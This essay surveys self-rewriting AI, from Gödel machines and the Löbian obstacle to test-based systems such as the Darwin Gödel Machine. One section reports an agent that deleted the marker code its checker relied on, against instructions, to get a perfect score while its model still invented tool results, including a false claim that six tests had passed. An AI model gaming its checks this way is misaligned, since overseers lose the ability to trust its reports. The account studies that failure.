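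## What limits proof-based rewriting in practice

A Gödel machine can replace a slow search schedule with a faster one, but it has to use the slow schedule to find the proof for that change. How long this takes depends on the constant hidden in the initial searcher's guarantee.

### The cost of finding a proof

The constant depends mainly on 1/P(w), where P(w) is the prior probability of the proof technique that works. In a language with 64 instructions, a technique of 30 instructions has a probability of 64^(−30), so 1/P(w) is 64^30, or about 10^54. A computer running a billion billion steps per second would need about 10^36 seconds for that many steps, and the universe is about 4 × 10^17 seconds old. Thirty instructions is not long for a technique that has to write a new routine, collect the relevant axioms and derive a target theorem from them.

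Schmidhuber replies that fixed search methods do worse. By his estimate, comparable general problem solvers by Leonid Levin and Marcus Hutter typically have constants far above 10^1000, and they can never reduce them because their search procedures are fixed. A Gödel machine can rewrite its searcher and avoid the constant from then on. But the first such rewrite takes the most computation, because the machine must find the required proof with its original, slower searcher.

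Designers can shorten the first search by building in more knowledge. Schmidhuber ends the paper by asking which theorems would be most useful as extra axioms. Ready-made subroutines also help. Suppose adding them enlarges the language to 1,000 instructions but shortens the technique to five. Then 1/P(w) falls to 1,000^5, or 10^15, and the same computer can run 10^15 steps in a thousandth of a second. The whole search takes at most a few thousandths of a second for each step of the technique, which is often practical. But the designers have to guess which subroutines the machine will need.

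A proof search slows the program down even if it never succeeds. In *A Family of Gödel Machine Implementations*, Steunebrink and Schmidhuber (2011) suggest giving the searcher a fixed share of the processing time, such as 50 per cent. At that share, if the searcher never proves a target theorem, the program permanently runs at half the speed it could have had. They describe adding a searcher to an existing program as always harmless, because a computer twice as fast makes up for the loss, but that is true only if the owner has no better use for the faster computer.

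These practical limits arise even without undecidability or Löb's theorem. In the Goldbach run, a proof exists and the machine could check it quickly, but it might not find the proof within its lifetime.

### Improvements without a proof

Some rewrites would help even though the machine's axioms don't imply that they would. Schmidhuber accepts that the machine must ignore these, but adds that without a proof "humans cannot do much either". He also points out that Rice's theorem concerns functions with infinitely many possible inputs, while a machine with a limited lifetime meets only finitely many events. This removes one obstacle in principle, but there can still be far too many cases to check.

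Engineers rarely prove that a change is worthwhile. They try the new version on a sample of real work, compare the results, and keep the old version in case something goes wrong. They adopted encryption methods like RSA, for example, although nobody has proved that there is no fast way to break RSA. One-time pads are provably secure, but they need a secret key as long as the message. RSA's key can be much shorter, and the known attacks took too long when the key was long enough. A Gödel machine that used one-time pads couldn't justify switching to RSA without a proof, or an axiom, about how hard RSA is to break.

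Schmidhuber answers that the machine can also reason about evidence. Its axioms include probability and statistics, it can record test results as theorems, and a target theorem is only about *expected* utility. If its axioms state that future tasks will come from the same distribution as past ones, the machine may be able to prove that a routine with better test results has a higher expected reward, which covers much of what engineers do.

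Standard probability theory doesn't easily handle the question of whether a fast method of breaking RSA exists. The question is mathematical, and the theory gives a mathematical statement a probability of 1 if it is provable and 0 if it is refutable, even when nobody knows which. A logical inductor can give such a statement a probability in between, but the usual axioms of probability don't explain how to do this. Engineers who rely on tests also make assumptions, but they don't have to write them all down first, and they can drop one when it fails.

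In the general case, a Gödel machine's goal is its total reward over its whole life, so a complete test of one way of behaving would use up that life. Schmidhuber presents proof as a way of predicting the result of a test that nobody has time to run. Engineers use shorter tests and several copies of a program instead. They can do quite a lot this way without a proof, but they accept the risk that a short test may mislead them, which the Gödel machine's rule excludes.

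### Axioms about a real machine

A proof about a rewrite is only as reliable as the axioms that describe the computer, its environment and its goal. Under one of Schmidhuber's hardware axioms, the instruction pointer (the register that holds the address of the next instruction) increases by one in each cycle unless the program jumps elsewhere or the pointer has reached its maximum. This is true of an ideal processor, but in a real one a fault can change a bit of the pointer at any time.

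Davis and Myreen (2015), in *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*, separate the program from the hardware it runs on. A proof can answer the exact question of whether a program would do its job on a computer that follows its instruction set, but whether a physical computer does follow it is an inexact question that belongs to physics.

Schmidhuber suggests that a realistic Gödel machine should treat its own hardware as unreliable, so that its theorems hold only with some probability. For example, if each of a million proof steps has a one-in-a-billion chance of an undetected error, the chance of an error somewhere in the proof is about one in a thousand. The machine could include this risk in its calculation. Probabilities also make a wrong prediction less damaging. When the routine took 4,000 cycles instead of the predicted 1,000, the measurement contradicted the machine's axiom.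 If the axiom had given 1,000 cycles a probability of 99 per cent, the measurement would have been surprising but not contradictory. However, the error rates are themselves axioms that someone has to set correctly.

The environment is harder to describe than the hardware. One of Schmidhuber's examples is a robot that needs at least a litre of petrol an hour and has to find hidden depots in partly unknown surroundings. It is rewarded in proportion to how long it keeps running. To prove that a new search pattern will keep it running longer than its current one, it has to assume something about where depots are likely to be. A weak assumption, such as that the surroundings follow some computer program, is easy to accept but may not be enough to prove that either pattern is better. Assuming that depots are always beside roads would make the proof easy, but that might be false. Schmidhuber proposes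 an assumption of intermediate strength, that surroundings which take a lot of computation to produce are unlikely. If this is true, the robot can use it to make near-optimal predictions.

The proof also takes the goal as given. Steunebrink and Schmidhuber warn that a machine with a badly chosen utility function will tend towards a "poor" program, and more computing power for the proof search would only speed this up.

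### Does the Gödel machine meet the Löbian obstacle?

Even with true axioms and unlimited time, a Gödel machine may have to judge a rewrite that will use its own proofs to justify further rewrites. Fallenstein and Soares treat staying unchanged as a rewrite into an identical machine, so the machine always chooses between two successors. Suppose the default successor, G, keeps the current proof searcher, while the candidate, G′, has one that tries proof techniques in a slightly different order. Both reason in T. Under the relaxed rule, the machine must prove that G′ will earn at least as much as G.

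G′ will make a later rewrite only after proving that it does no harm. This helps predict how well G′ will do only if whatever G′ proves is true, which the parent in the register example couldn't prove. Suppose a later rewrite would erase the problem solver. To rule out harm from that rewrite, T would have to prove "if T proves that erasing the problem solver does no harm, then it does no harm". By Löb's theorem, T can prove this only if it also proves that erasing the problem solver does no harm.

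Fallenstein and Soares conclude that Gödel machines run into the Löbian obstacle when a potential successor uses the same theory. A machine could be restricted to successors with weaker theories, but Fallenstein and Soares find that undesirable.

The Gödel machine can sometimes prove that a rewrite is better without proving that its later rewrites will be good, because it only has to compare two versions of itself. Suppose a candidate replaces the routine that doubles numbers with a faster one, and the machine can prove that both versions will make the same later rewrites at the same times. If T is unsound and one of those rewrites is disastrous, the disaster will happen whether or not the machine switches now, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

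The difficulty returns as soon as the two versions would rewrite themselves differently, or even at different times. Schmidhuber's example of an easy rewrite, doubling the speed of a routine in the proof searcher, is less simple than it looks. Suppose a machine earns 1 per cycle and has 2,000 cycles left. Its present searcher will find a certain rewrite after 1,000 cycles, and a faster one would find it after 500:

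| What the later rewrite really does | Total reward with the present searcher | Total reward with the faster searcher |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles the reward | 1,000 × 1 + 1,000 × 2 = 3,000 | 500 × 1 + 1,500 × 2 = 3,500 |
| Ends the reward, despite a proof that it would help | 1,000 × 1 = 1,000 | 500 × 1 = 500 |

The faster searcher is better only if the proof it later finds is right. To prove that it is better without working out the later rewrite in advance, the machine has to trust proofs in T that it hasn't seen. This problem doesn't arise in the Goldbach run, because the machine earns its reward by finishing a task. A faster version that does the same work in the same order either finishes sooner or fails at the same point, in which case neither version earns a reward.

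Fallenstein and Soares describe a second difficulty, for machines that require a rewrite to be *strictly* better than staying unchanged. T can't prove its own consistency, so the machine can't rule out that its unchanged self reasons in an inconsistent theory. Such a theory would prove every target theorem, including the one for the best possible rewrite, and the unchanged machine might happen to prove that one next. The machine therefore can't prove that the candidate is better than staying unchanged. They apply this argument to every candidate, but it has exceptions. In Schmidhuber's lever example, pressing the lever already earns the maximum reward, and the unchanged machine would waste at least a few more cycles before pressing it, which no proof it found could make up for. But most tasks have no such obvious maximum.

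A simpler design avoids much of the problem by never changing the searcher. It rewrites only the problem solver, and compares the new solver with the old one as if each would then run unchanged, so its proofs don't need to mention the searcher's future decisions. But it can never speed up its own search, which was Schmidhuber's objection to Levin's and Hutter's methods. And if a new solver makes its own rewrites based on proofs in the same theory, the problem of trust arises again for the solver.

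### Attempts to build a Gödel machine

In 2011, Steunebrink and Schmidhuber knew of no earlier full implementation of the Gödel machine. They found that the original design left out details a programmer needs. The utility function adds up rewards over future cycles, which is hard to turn into a program. The target theorem mentions switchbit but not switchprog, the program that starts when the bit changes. It was also unclear how the machine should store its model of the environment, the rewards and its remaining lifetime.

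Their solution uses *continuations*, which are descriptions of what a program will do next. For example, a continuation might be "run A, then run B if A succeeds and C if it fails". The revised target theorem compares two continuations that start from the same expected future state:

> utility of "wait until time t, then run switchprog" > utility of "run the scheduler as usual"

The scheduler alternates between the problem solver and the searcher. The new form suggests another way to look for rewrites. Instead of producing theorems until one has the right form, the machine can copy its own state, choose a candidate and a switching time, and run both continuations inside the copy. It continues until it settles the inequality or the switching time passes. Unlike in an ordinary test, a few good results aren't enough, because the inequality covers all the reward the machine will ever receive.

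Steunebrink and Schmidhuber wrote a virtual machine, a program that imitates a computer, to run a language in which programs can inspect and change themselves. A second paper, *Towards an Actual Gödel Machine Implementation*, followed in 2012. In an October 2013 interview, Muehlhauser's *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*, Steunebrink said the system, called Sleight, could translate programs written in the language Scheme and pause a running program to inspect it at about 50 million points per second. He considered the technical problem of self-inspection solved.

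For the proofs, the team was still encoding the rules by which Sleight runs its programs, so that a program inside Sleight could reason about them. Automated proving usually relies on the assumption that its subject does not change, but a Gödel machine's prover is part of the running program it has to analyse. Steunebrink also mentioned Löb's theorem as a possible hurdle. Neither the 2011 paper nor the interview describes a rewrite that a machine proved worthwhile and then carried out.

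Michael Zhang, a doctoral student at Toronto, wrote in the blog post *Godel Machines* that a practical Gödel machine still seemed some way off. Zhang thought the proof searcher was clearly the hard part, and that assuming a searcher that can work out expected utilities "almost feels like cheating". If a Gödel machine would be general AI, building one must be at least as hard as building general AI. Zhang suggested approximating the searcher instead.

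### Milawa, a prover that replaces its own checker

A less ambitious program does rewrite a central part of itself after a proof. Milawa, which Jared Davis developed for a 2009 doctoral thesis, is a theorem prover, a program that helps people construct and check proofs. Its core is 1,700 lines of code in the language Lisp, and the first 800 lines define a proof checker. This original checker accepts only proofs with every small step written out. For example, it has no rule for turning "A or B" into "B or A", so a proof needs three lines:

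1. A or B. This is given.
2. Not A, or A. This is a basic rule of the logic.
3. B or A. This follows from lines 1 and 2 by the cut rule, which derives "B or C" from "A or B" and "not A, or C". Here C is A.

Proofs of any interest become extremely long in this style. A more powerful checker could accept the swap as a single step. Milawa's users can install such a checker with a command called *switch*, but only after they have proved a *fidelity claim* about it, as Davis and Myreen explain. Leaving out some technical details, the claim is:

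> If the new checker accepts something as a proof of φ, then there is a proof of φ that the original checker would accept.

The proof of the fidelity claim describes a procedure that expands each use of the new rule into the three lines above. After the current checker verifies the proof, the new checker takes over.

Davis installed ten new checkers in this way. One of the later ones can rewrite formulas using rules that apply only under certain conditions, and the last is a theorem prover that can carry out a whole sequence of search tactics as a single proof step. According to Davis's web page *Milawa*, this prover also found the proofs for the earlier checkers and wrote them out in a form the original checker could verify. The proofs for the whole series cover about 13,000 theorems and take up 8 gigabytes.

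Milawa doesn't conflict with Löb's theorem, because the fidelity claim is only about what can be proved. The claim is that if the new checker accepts a proof of φ, the original checker would accept a longer proof of φ. Milawa's logic can prove this, just as T can prove facts about any other procedure that transforms proofs. To conclude that φ is true, the logic would also have to prove "if the original checker accepts a proof of φ, then φ". By Löb's theorem, it can do this only for formulas that it already proves. Milawa doesn't need that step, because its designers built the rule for switching checkers into the core, so it only has to check that the fidelity claim has a proof.

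People who use Milawa do need the step. A proof of the fidelity claim gives them a reason to trust the new checker only if the claim is true, and they infer that it is true from their belief that the logic is sound. If the logic is sound, the first new checker accepts only theorems of the original logic, so the proof it checks for the second new checker is also reliable. The same reasoning applies to each later checker.

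Davis and Myreen later supported this belief with a proof in HOL4, a separate theorem prover with a stronger logic. They proved that Milawa's logic is sound, that the core implements it correctly, and that Jitawa, a system written to run Milawa, executes the core correctly. The result covers 8,200 lines of machine code. It still relies on HOL4, an unverified 200-line helper program, and a processor that matches their model. The grounds for trusting Milawa come from a stronger theory outside it, as they did when a parent with theory T+1 approved a successor with theory T.

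Unlike the successors in that chain, Milawa's checkers all have the same logical strength. The last one proves only theorems that the first could have verified with enough time and memory, but its proofs can be shorter. A Gödel machine could use the same method to install a faster checker if its designers added a rule that allowed it. It couldn't always justify the change with a target theorem, because a faster checker may lead to earlier or different rewrites, and a fidelity claim doesn't show that those rewrites will increase the machine's reward.

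### Proofs written by AI

AI systems have made proofs much easier to find. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, written in 17 million lines of Lean, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude, the company's AI, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct the day after its release, following several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

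A trained model can reduce the search constant by generating likely techniques first instead of trying them in a fixed order. If it generates the right 30-instruction technique once in a million attempts, the constant is around 10^6 instead of 10^54. Schmidhuber's optimality theorem holds for any initial searcher, so a Gödel machine could start with such a model.

Mathematical results can also make new rewrites provable. Alpöge's proof also covers the generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which are related to the function in Riemann's conjecture. Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, confirmed both results with computer checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). In 1976, Gary Miller published a fast test for prime numbers that is correct for every number if the generalized hypothesis is true. For 50 years, a gate that required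 a proof would have had to reject a rewrite that relied on Miller's test, but it could now accept it.

Researchers are applying the same methods to ordinary software. *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (Wesselink and colleagues, 2026) covers Dafny, a language in which programmers state what their code should do and an automatic prover checks that it does. The paper cites earlier findings that writing such statements and proofs takes considerable effort and expertise, and lists several projects that use language models to help. One, ATLAS, generates complete verified programs on a large scale. *SWE-Proof* (2026) examines whether language models can fix real software problems and supply machine-checked proofs with the fixes.

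These proofs still depend on a correct statement of the goal. Suppose an AI system has to write a program that doubles its input, but the specification requires only an even output. The program "Output 0" meets that specification, and any checker would accept the proof. The title of *Verified but Vacuous* (2026), a paper on failures in AI-written verified code, describes this case well. If the system writes both the specification and the program, a valid proof shows only that the program meets the specification, so someone still has to check that the specification matches what the owner wanted.

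A target theorem is about a particular computer in a particular environment, so its proof relies on axioms that describe both. A better prover can work out the consequences of an axiom about where the petrol depots are, but it can't make the axiom true. The Riemann hypothesis is easier in this respect, because mathematicians agree on what it means even though no one has proved it.

*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) combines AI-written proofs with a small trusted gate. A language model, a person or a search procedure proposes a change to a running system and supplies evidence that the change is acceptable. In Amin's working example, the system is an interpreter (a program that runs other programs) and the evidence is a proof in Lean. The gate accepts a change only if programs that already worked will still give the same results.

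One accepted change gives a meaning to expressions that begin with a number. (2 3 4) now multiplies the numbers and gives 24, while (+ 1 2) still gives 3. The gate rejects another change that would double every numerical result, because (+ 1 2) would then give 6. Like Milawa's fidelity claim, this rule compares the new version with the original and doesn't require a proof that Lean is sound. It also doesn't require the change to be useful, so the proposer has to judge that separately.

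Amin's gate can itself change if the proposed change passes another gate one level up. Amin lists the theory of repeated changes like this among the open questions. A system that reasons in Lean can easily check each new proof when it arrives. But to approve a successor that will act on its own Lean proofs, the system would have to establish in advance that those proofs will be right. If Lean is consistent, it contains no general proof of this, so even the most capable AI could not find one.

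## Self-rewriting systems that test instead of prove

Amin's gate can require a proof because its rule for accepting a change is exact. Most changes to an AI system have no such rule. For example, a coding agent is a language model with tools for reading, writing and running code. Suppose someone proposes adding a tool that runs tests. Whether this helps depends on how the model uses the tool, and a tool that helps one agent may hinder another. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) give this example in *Darwin Gödel Machine* and conclude that proving such changes beneficial is impossible in practice.

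A self-rewriting system can make a change first and then measure the result on a set of programming tasks. A Gödel machine needs a theorem about its expected reward for the rest of its lifetime, but this system needs only a score, such as 100 tasks solved out of 200. It can therefore try changes that nobody could prove worthwhile, but a higher score doesn't guarantee that the new version is really better.

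### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The system never modifies its language model, which for most of the work is Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in 2024. The rest of the agent is Python code, including its prompts, its tools and the procedure for calling the model, and the agent may rewrite any of it. The first version had only two tools, one for running commands and one that could view or overwrite only whole files.

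An archive stores the first version and its descendants. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of faults in real Python projects, each round goes as follows:

1. A fixed program picks a parent from the archive.
2. A second language model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task that the parent failed. It proposes one general improvement and writes it up as a request to a software engineer.
3. The parent carries out this request on its own code, which produces a child.
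4. The child attempts 10 tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more. If it then has a score above 40 per cent and is among the best two in the archive, it attempts another 140.
5. Any child that can still edit code joins the archive, even if its score is lower than its parent's.

In step 2, o1's input also includes the hidden tests for the failed task, so answers could leak into the agent's code. Zhang, Hu and colleagues inspected the records and the changes by hand and found no sign of this.

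The chance of becoming a parent depends on a version's score, α, and on n, the number of its children that can still edit code. It is proportional to

> 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

The first factor favours high scores, and the second favours versions with few children. For example, a version that solves 50 per cent of its tasks and has nine working children gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. A version that solves 20 per cent but has no children gets about 0.047, so the two are almost equally likely to be chosen. The system keeps weak versions as possible parents because they may lead to strong ones. The best version on SWE-bench had two ancestors that scored lower than their own parents.

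Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran the system for 80 rounds on SWE-bench and for another 80 on Polyglot, a benchmark of smaller tasks in several programming languages. They also ran it with parts removed or changed:

| System | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| First version | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system, best version | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The highest scorer is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
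| The first version writes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive: the latest working version is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

On the whole of Polyglot, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent.

The archive made the largest difference. Without it, the system gained almost nothing, because one bad change made every later one harder. Self-improvement in the strict sense contributed less. When the first version wrote every change, so that the system never got better at writing them, the score on SWE-bench still rose by 19 points, compared with 30 for the full system. Most of the gain therefore came from trying many changes and building on the good ones. The full system also had an advantage in this comparison, because its run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, while the runs in the last two rows cost about $10,000 each.

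The useful changes were the kind a programmer might make. One version could replace a single passage in a file instead of overwriting the whole file. Others made several attempts at a task and used a language model to choose the best.

### A perfect score without a solution

In a separate experiment, Zhang, Hu and colleagues used the system to correct a fault in the language model. When its input was very long, the model sometimes wrote a command and an invented result as plain text without running the command. In one case, it wrote that six tests had passed when it had run none.

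The agent's code put special markers in the record whenever a tool ran. A checker then searched the model's own text for these markers, since finding them there meant that the model was imitating a tool's output. A version could score up to 2 points, for avoiding such imitations and for using its tools.

One version scored 1.67 legitimately. Another got the full 2 points after only two modifications, but it had deleted the code that added the markers, despite an instruction not to change them. Without the markers, the model could still invent results and the checker could not detect them.

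The researchers had hidden the checker's code from the agents, and found that this kind of cheating was more common when the code was visible. Hiding it wasn't enough here, because the checker relied on markers produced by code that the agent could edit. The self-referring candidate that defeats every gate has to run the gate first, but this version succeeded without any access to the checker.

### Three related designs

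*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) describes a similar system built at about the same time. Two later designs keep the archive. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) chooses parents by the success of their descendants, and *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) lets the system improve its evaluators as well.

| System | What it may rewrite | What stays fixed | What judges a version |
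|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's code | The language models, the rule for choosing parents and the tasks | Its score on the tasks |
| Self-improving coding agent | The agent's code, including its helper agents and overseer | The language models and the rule for choosing parents | Its score, cost and speed |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | The agent's code | The language models, the search rules and the tasks | Its own score and, when choosing parents, its descendants' scores |
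| Red Queen Gödel Machine | The agents that do the tasks, their evaluators and the agent that edits both | The language models, the code that runs the search and the reference data for evaluators | Tests where they exist, and evaluators that must themselves do well on the reference data |

*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) similarly separates the Darwin Gödel Machine's changing code and archive from the model and test results, which come from outside. As long as those outside resources stay fixed, one unchanging program with access to them could simulate the whole process. Rewriting may help the system find a good agent sooner, but it doesn't extend what the system could compute in principle.

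In Robeyns and colleagues' design, the highest-rated version so far always writes the next one. Half of the rating comes from the version's benchmark score, a quarter from low cost and a quarter from speed. A version gets no credit for cost if it spends $10 or more on a problem, and none for speed if it reaches the time limit of 300 seconds. This formula gives a rating of 0.5 both to an agent that solves every problem just within the time limit for $10 each and to an agent that gives up immediately at no cost.

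Their agent didn't exploit this. On 50 tasks from SWE-bench, its score rose from 17 to 53 per cent in 14 rounds, though it fell from 44 to 27 per cent between rounds 12 and 13. The agent improved little on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions, which its reasoning model already answered well on its own. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that the extra reasoning steps the agent added sometimes interrupted the model's own reasoning.

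Both designs assume that a version that is good at programming is also good at improving itself. Wang and colleagues checked this by comparing the score each system used to choose parents with the best result among a version's descendants. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the correlation was 0.29 for the Darwin Gödel Machine and 0.44 for the self-improving coding agent, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

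The Huxley-Gödel Machine therefore pools the results of a version and all its descendants. Suppose version A solves 12 of 20 tasks and its descendants solve 8 of 40, while version B solves 8 of 20 and its descendants solve 28 of 40. A's own score is higher, but B's pooled score is 36 out of 60 and A's is 20 out of 60, so the system is more likely to choose B as a parent. In the same experiments, pooled scores correlated at 0.78 with the best later result after Wang and colleagues excluded the results most directly involved in the comparison.

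All three systems then started from an agent that solved 24 of the 60 tasks. The Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 34, the Darwin Gödel Machine 32 and the self-improving coding agent 30. A lead of two tasks could easily be luck. The saving in computation is clearer, since the Huxley-Gödel Machine used 517 hours of processor time and the Darwin Gödel Machine used 1,231.

Wang and colleagues, who include Schmidhuber, also prove that a system could make the same choices as a Gödel machine if it knew the exact expected score of each version's best descendant. They assume that proofs use no resources, that researchers can repeat any test under the same conditions, and that only the final version's score matters. These assumptions remove much of the original problem's difficulty, because a Gödel machine runs only once and spends part of that run searching for proofs. A real system also can only estimate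 the expected score, because it depends on versions that don't exist yet.

### Evaluators that change too

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the procedure that turns a failed task into an instruction, and the agent can't edit it. *Hyperagents* (2026) makes this procedure editable. The Red Queen Gödel Machine also makes the evaluators editable, which lets it work on tasks that have no automatic test, such as writing scientific papers.

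The system divides the search into periods called epochs. During an epoch, one evaluator stays frozen and grades every agent, while possible replacements are tested on reference data with known answers, such as past decisions to accept or reject papers. A replacement takes over at the end of the epoch only if it does better than the current evaluator on these data. The system then discards every score that depended on the old evaluator, because scores from different evaluators aren't comparable.

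For programming, Iacob and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra at its low reasoning setting. On tasks held back from the search, the best agent solved 82.1 per cent, compared with 75.0 per cent for a system with fixed evaluators. The model alone solved 68.8 per cent at the same setting.

The method also corrected a bias towards AI-written papers. An AI reviewer from the system with fixed evaluators accepted them 1.4 to 1.9 times as often as human-written ones. The Red Queen Gödel Machine rewarded new reviewers for rejecting the AI-written papers that their predecessor had accepted. The final reviewer accepted both kinds at similar rates and agreed with 80 per cent of the reference decisions.

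Progress is harder to judge when the final evaluators are also AI systems. Four AI reviewers accepted 5, 31, 40 and 86 per cent of the best writer's papers, and no human reviewed the papers. All four accepted more papers from this writer than from the one evolved with fixed evaluators, which suggests a real change, but their disagreement leaves the papers' quality unclear. In proof writing, the best agent averaged 4.33 out of 7, against 4.07 for a system designed by people. Without the Red Queen system's own grader on the panel, the agent averaged 4.03 and the human-designed system 4.08.

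Von Neumann said that when machines check other machines, the last one always goes unchecked. In systems that test their rewrites, the reference data are the last check, and they are only as reliable as the tests and human judgements in them.

### What a passed test supports

If a version solves 100 of 200 tasks, and these are a random sample of its future work, it will probably solve between 43 and 57 per cent of that work. But self-improving systems choose versions because they did well on those same tasks, which makes this estimate unreliable.

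Suppose 80 versions can each solve 40 per cent of all possible tasks, and each attempts 50 of them. If their scores vary independently, the best will typically score about 56 per cent without being any better than the others. This may partly explain why the best version on Polyglot scored 38 per cent on the 50 tasks used in the search but 30.7 per cent on the whole benchmark, while the first version's score barely changed.

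Tests on new tasks give better evidence that a system has improved. In a longer run, the Huxley-Gödel Machine raised its score on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks from 53.2 to 61.4 per cent. On new tasks from a related benchmark, the same agent scored 40.1 per cent, against 34.8 for its first version, a gain about two-thirds as large.

Gains can also depend on the language model. The best Darwin Gödel Machine agent from the SWE-bench run scored about 40 points higher than the first version when both used the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But the best agent from the Polyglot run, which evolved with OpenAI's o3-mini, scored only 1.3 points higher than its first version with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Zhang, Hu and colleagues count both results as evidence that the improvements are general, though the second is weak support.

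A good score is even less informative about later rewrites. Every parent in the Darwin Gödel Machine could edit code, yet only 51 per cent of the children in the SWE-bench run still could. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this kind of self-rewriting, because no version has to prove in advance that its child's reasoning is sound. The system builds the child, runs it in an isolated environment and discards it if it fails. This is safe if a failed child can't do lasting damage and its faults appear during the test. A version that handles 200 test tasks well will pass even if it would make a disastrous change on the 201st. Repeated selection can also weaken abilities that the tasks don't measure, as in the earlier example of updates that lower the true score.

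### Testing in science and engineering

Zhang, Hu and colleagues defend their approach by comparing it to science, which builds on earlier results, and to evolution, which doesn't verify mutations in advance. This is a good defence of testing as a way to make progress. Requiring proof would have excluded the improvements these systems found, and attempts to build a Gödel machine have produced no comparable results.

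Engineering, science and evolution also rely on tests, but the comparison is only a weak reason to trust a program that has passed its tests. An engineer who has tested a beam with loads of 40 and 60 tonnes can usually trust it with 50, because a theory of materials connects the three cases. Programs lack this continuity, since changing one character can leave a thousand results correct and make the next one wrong. Scientists repeat experiments with fresh data, while a self-improving system may use the same tasks to choose among dozens of versions. Evolution tests changes on living organisms, and those that fail die or leave fewer offspring.

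If a program passes n independent tests without a failure, we can be about 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below 3/n. So 3,000 successful tests support a rate below one in 1,000. Fallenstein's chain of a billion rewrites needed a risk below one in 100 billion for each rewrite, which would take about 300 billion successful tests per rewrite. Testing works best when failures are common enough to observe and easy enough to undo. Zhang, Hu and colleagues themselves call benchmark gains "necessary but insufficient" as indicators of progress in AI.

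AI companies also rely on tests when releasing models that AI helped to build. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company delegates a growing share of AI development to AI systems, though none can yet design and develop its own successor unaided. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, bases its safety case on tests before release and on a comparison with an earlier model, Claude Fable 5. Anthropic had judged that Fable 5 posed very low alignment risk, meaning risk from a model acting against its developers' intentions. It found that Opus 5 was no more capable overall and had no new worrying properties of this kind. Such a comparison depends on the earlier judgement. In its September system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic changed its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", having become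 less certain after incidents involving models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that on 30 November the chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a 14-day wait before the company uses a new frontier model to improve later ones. Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) reports that the company has also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures can keep up.
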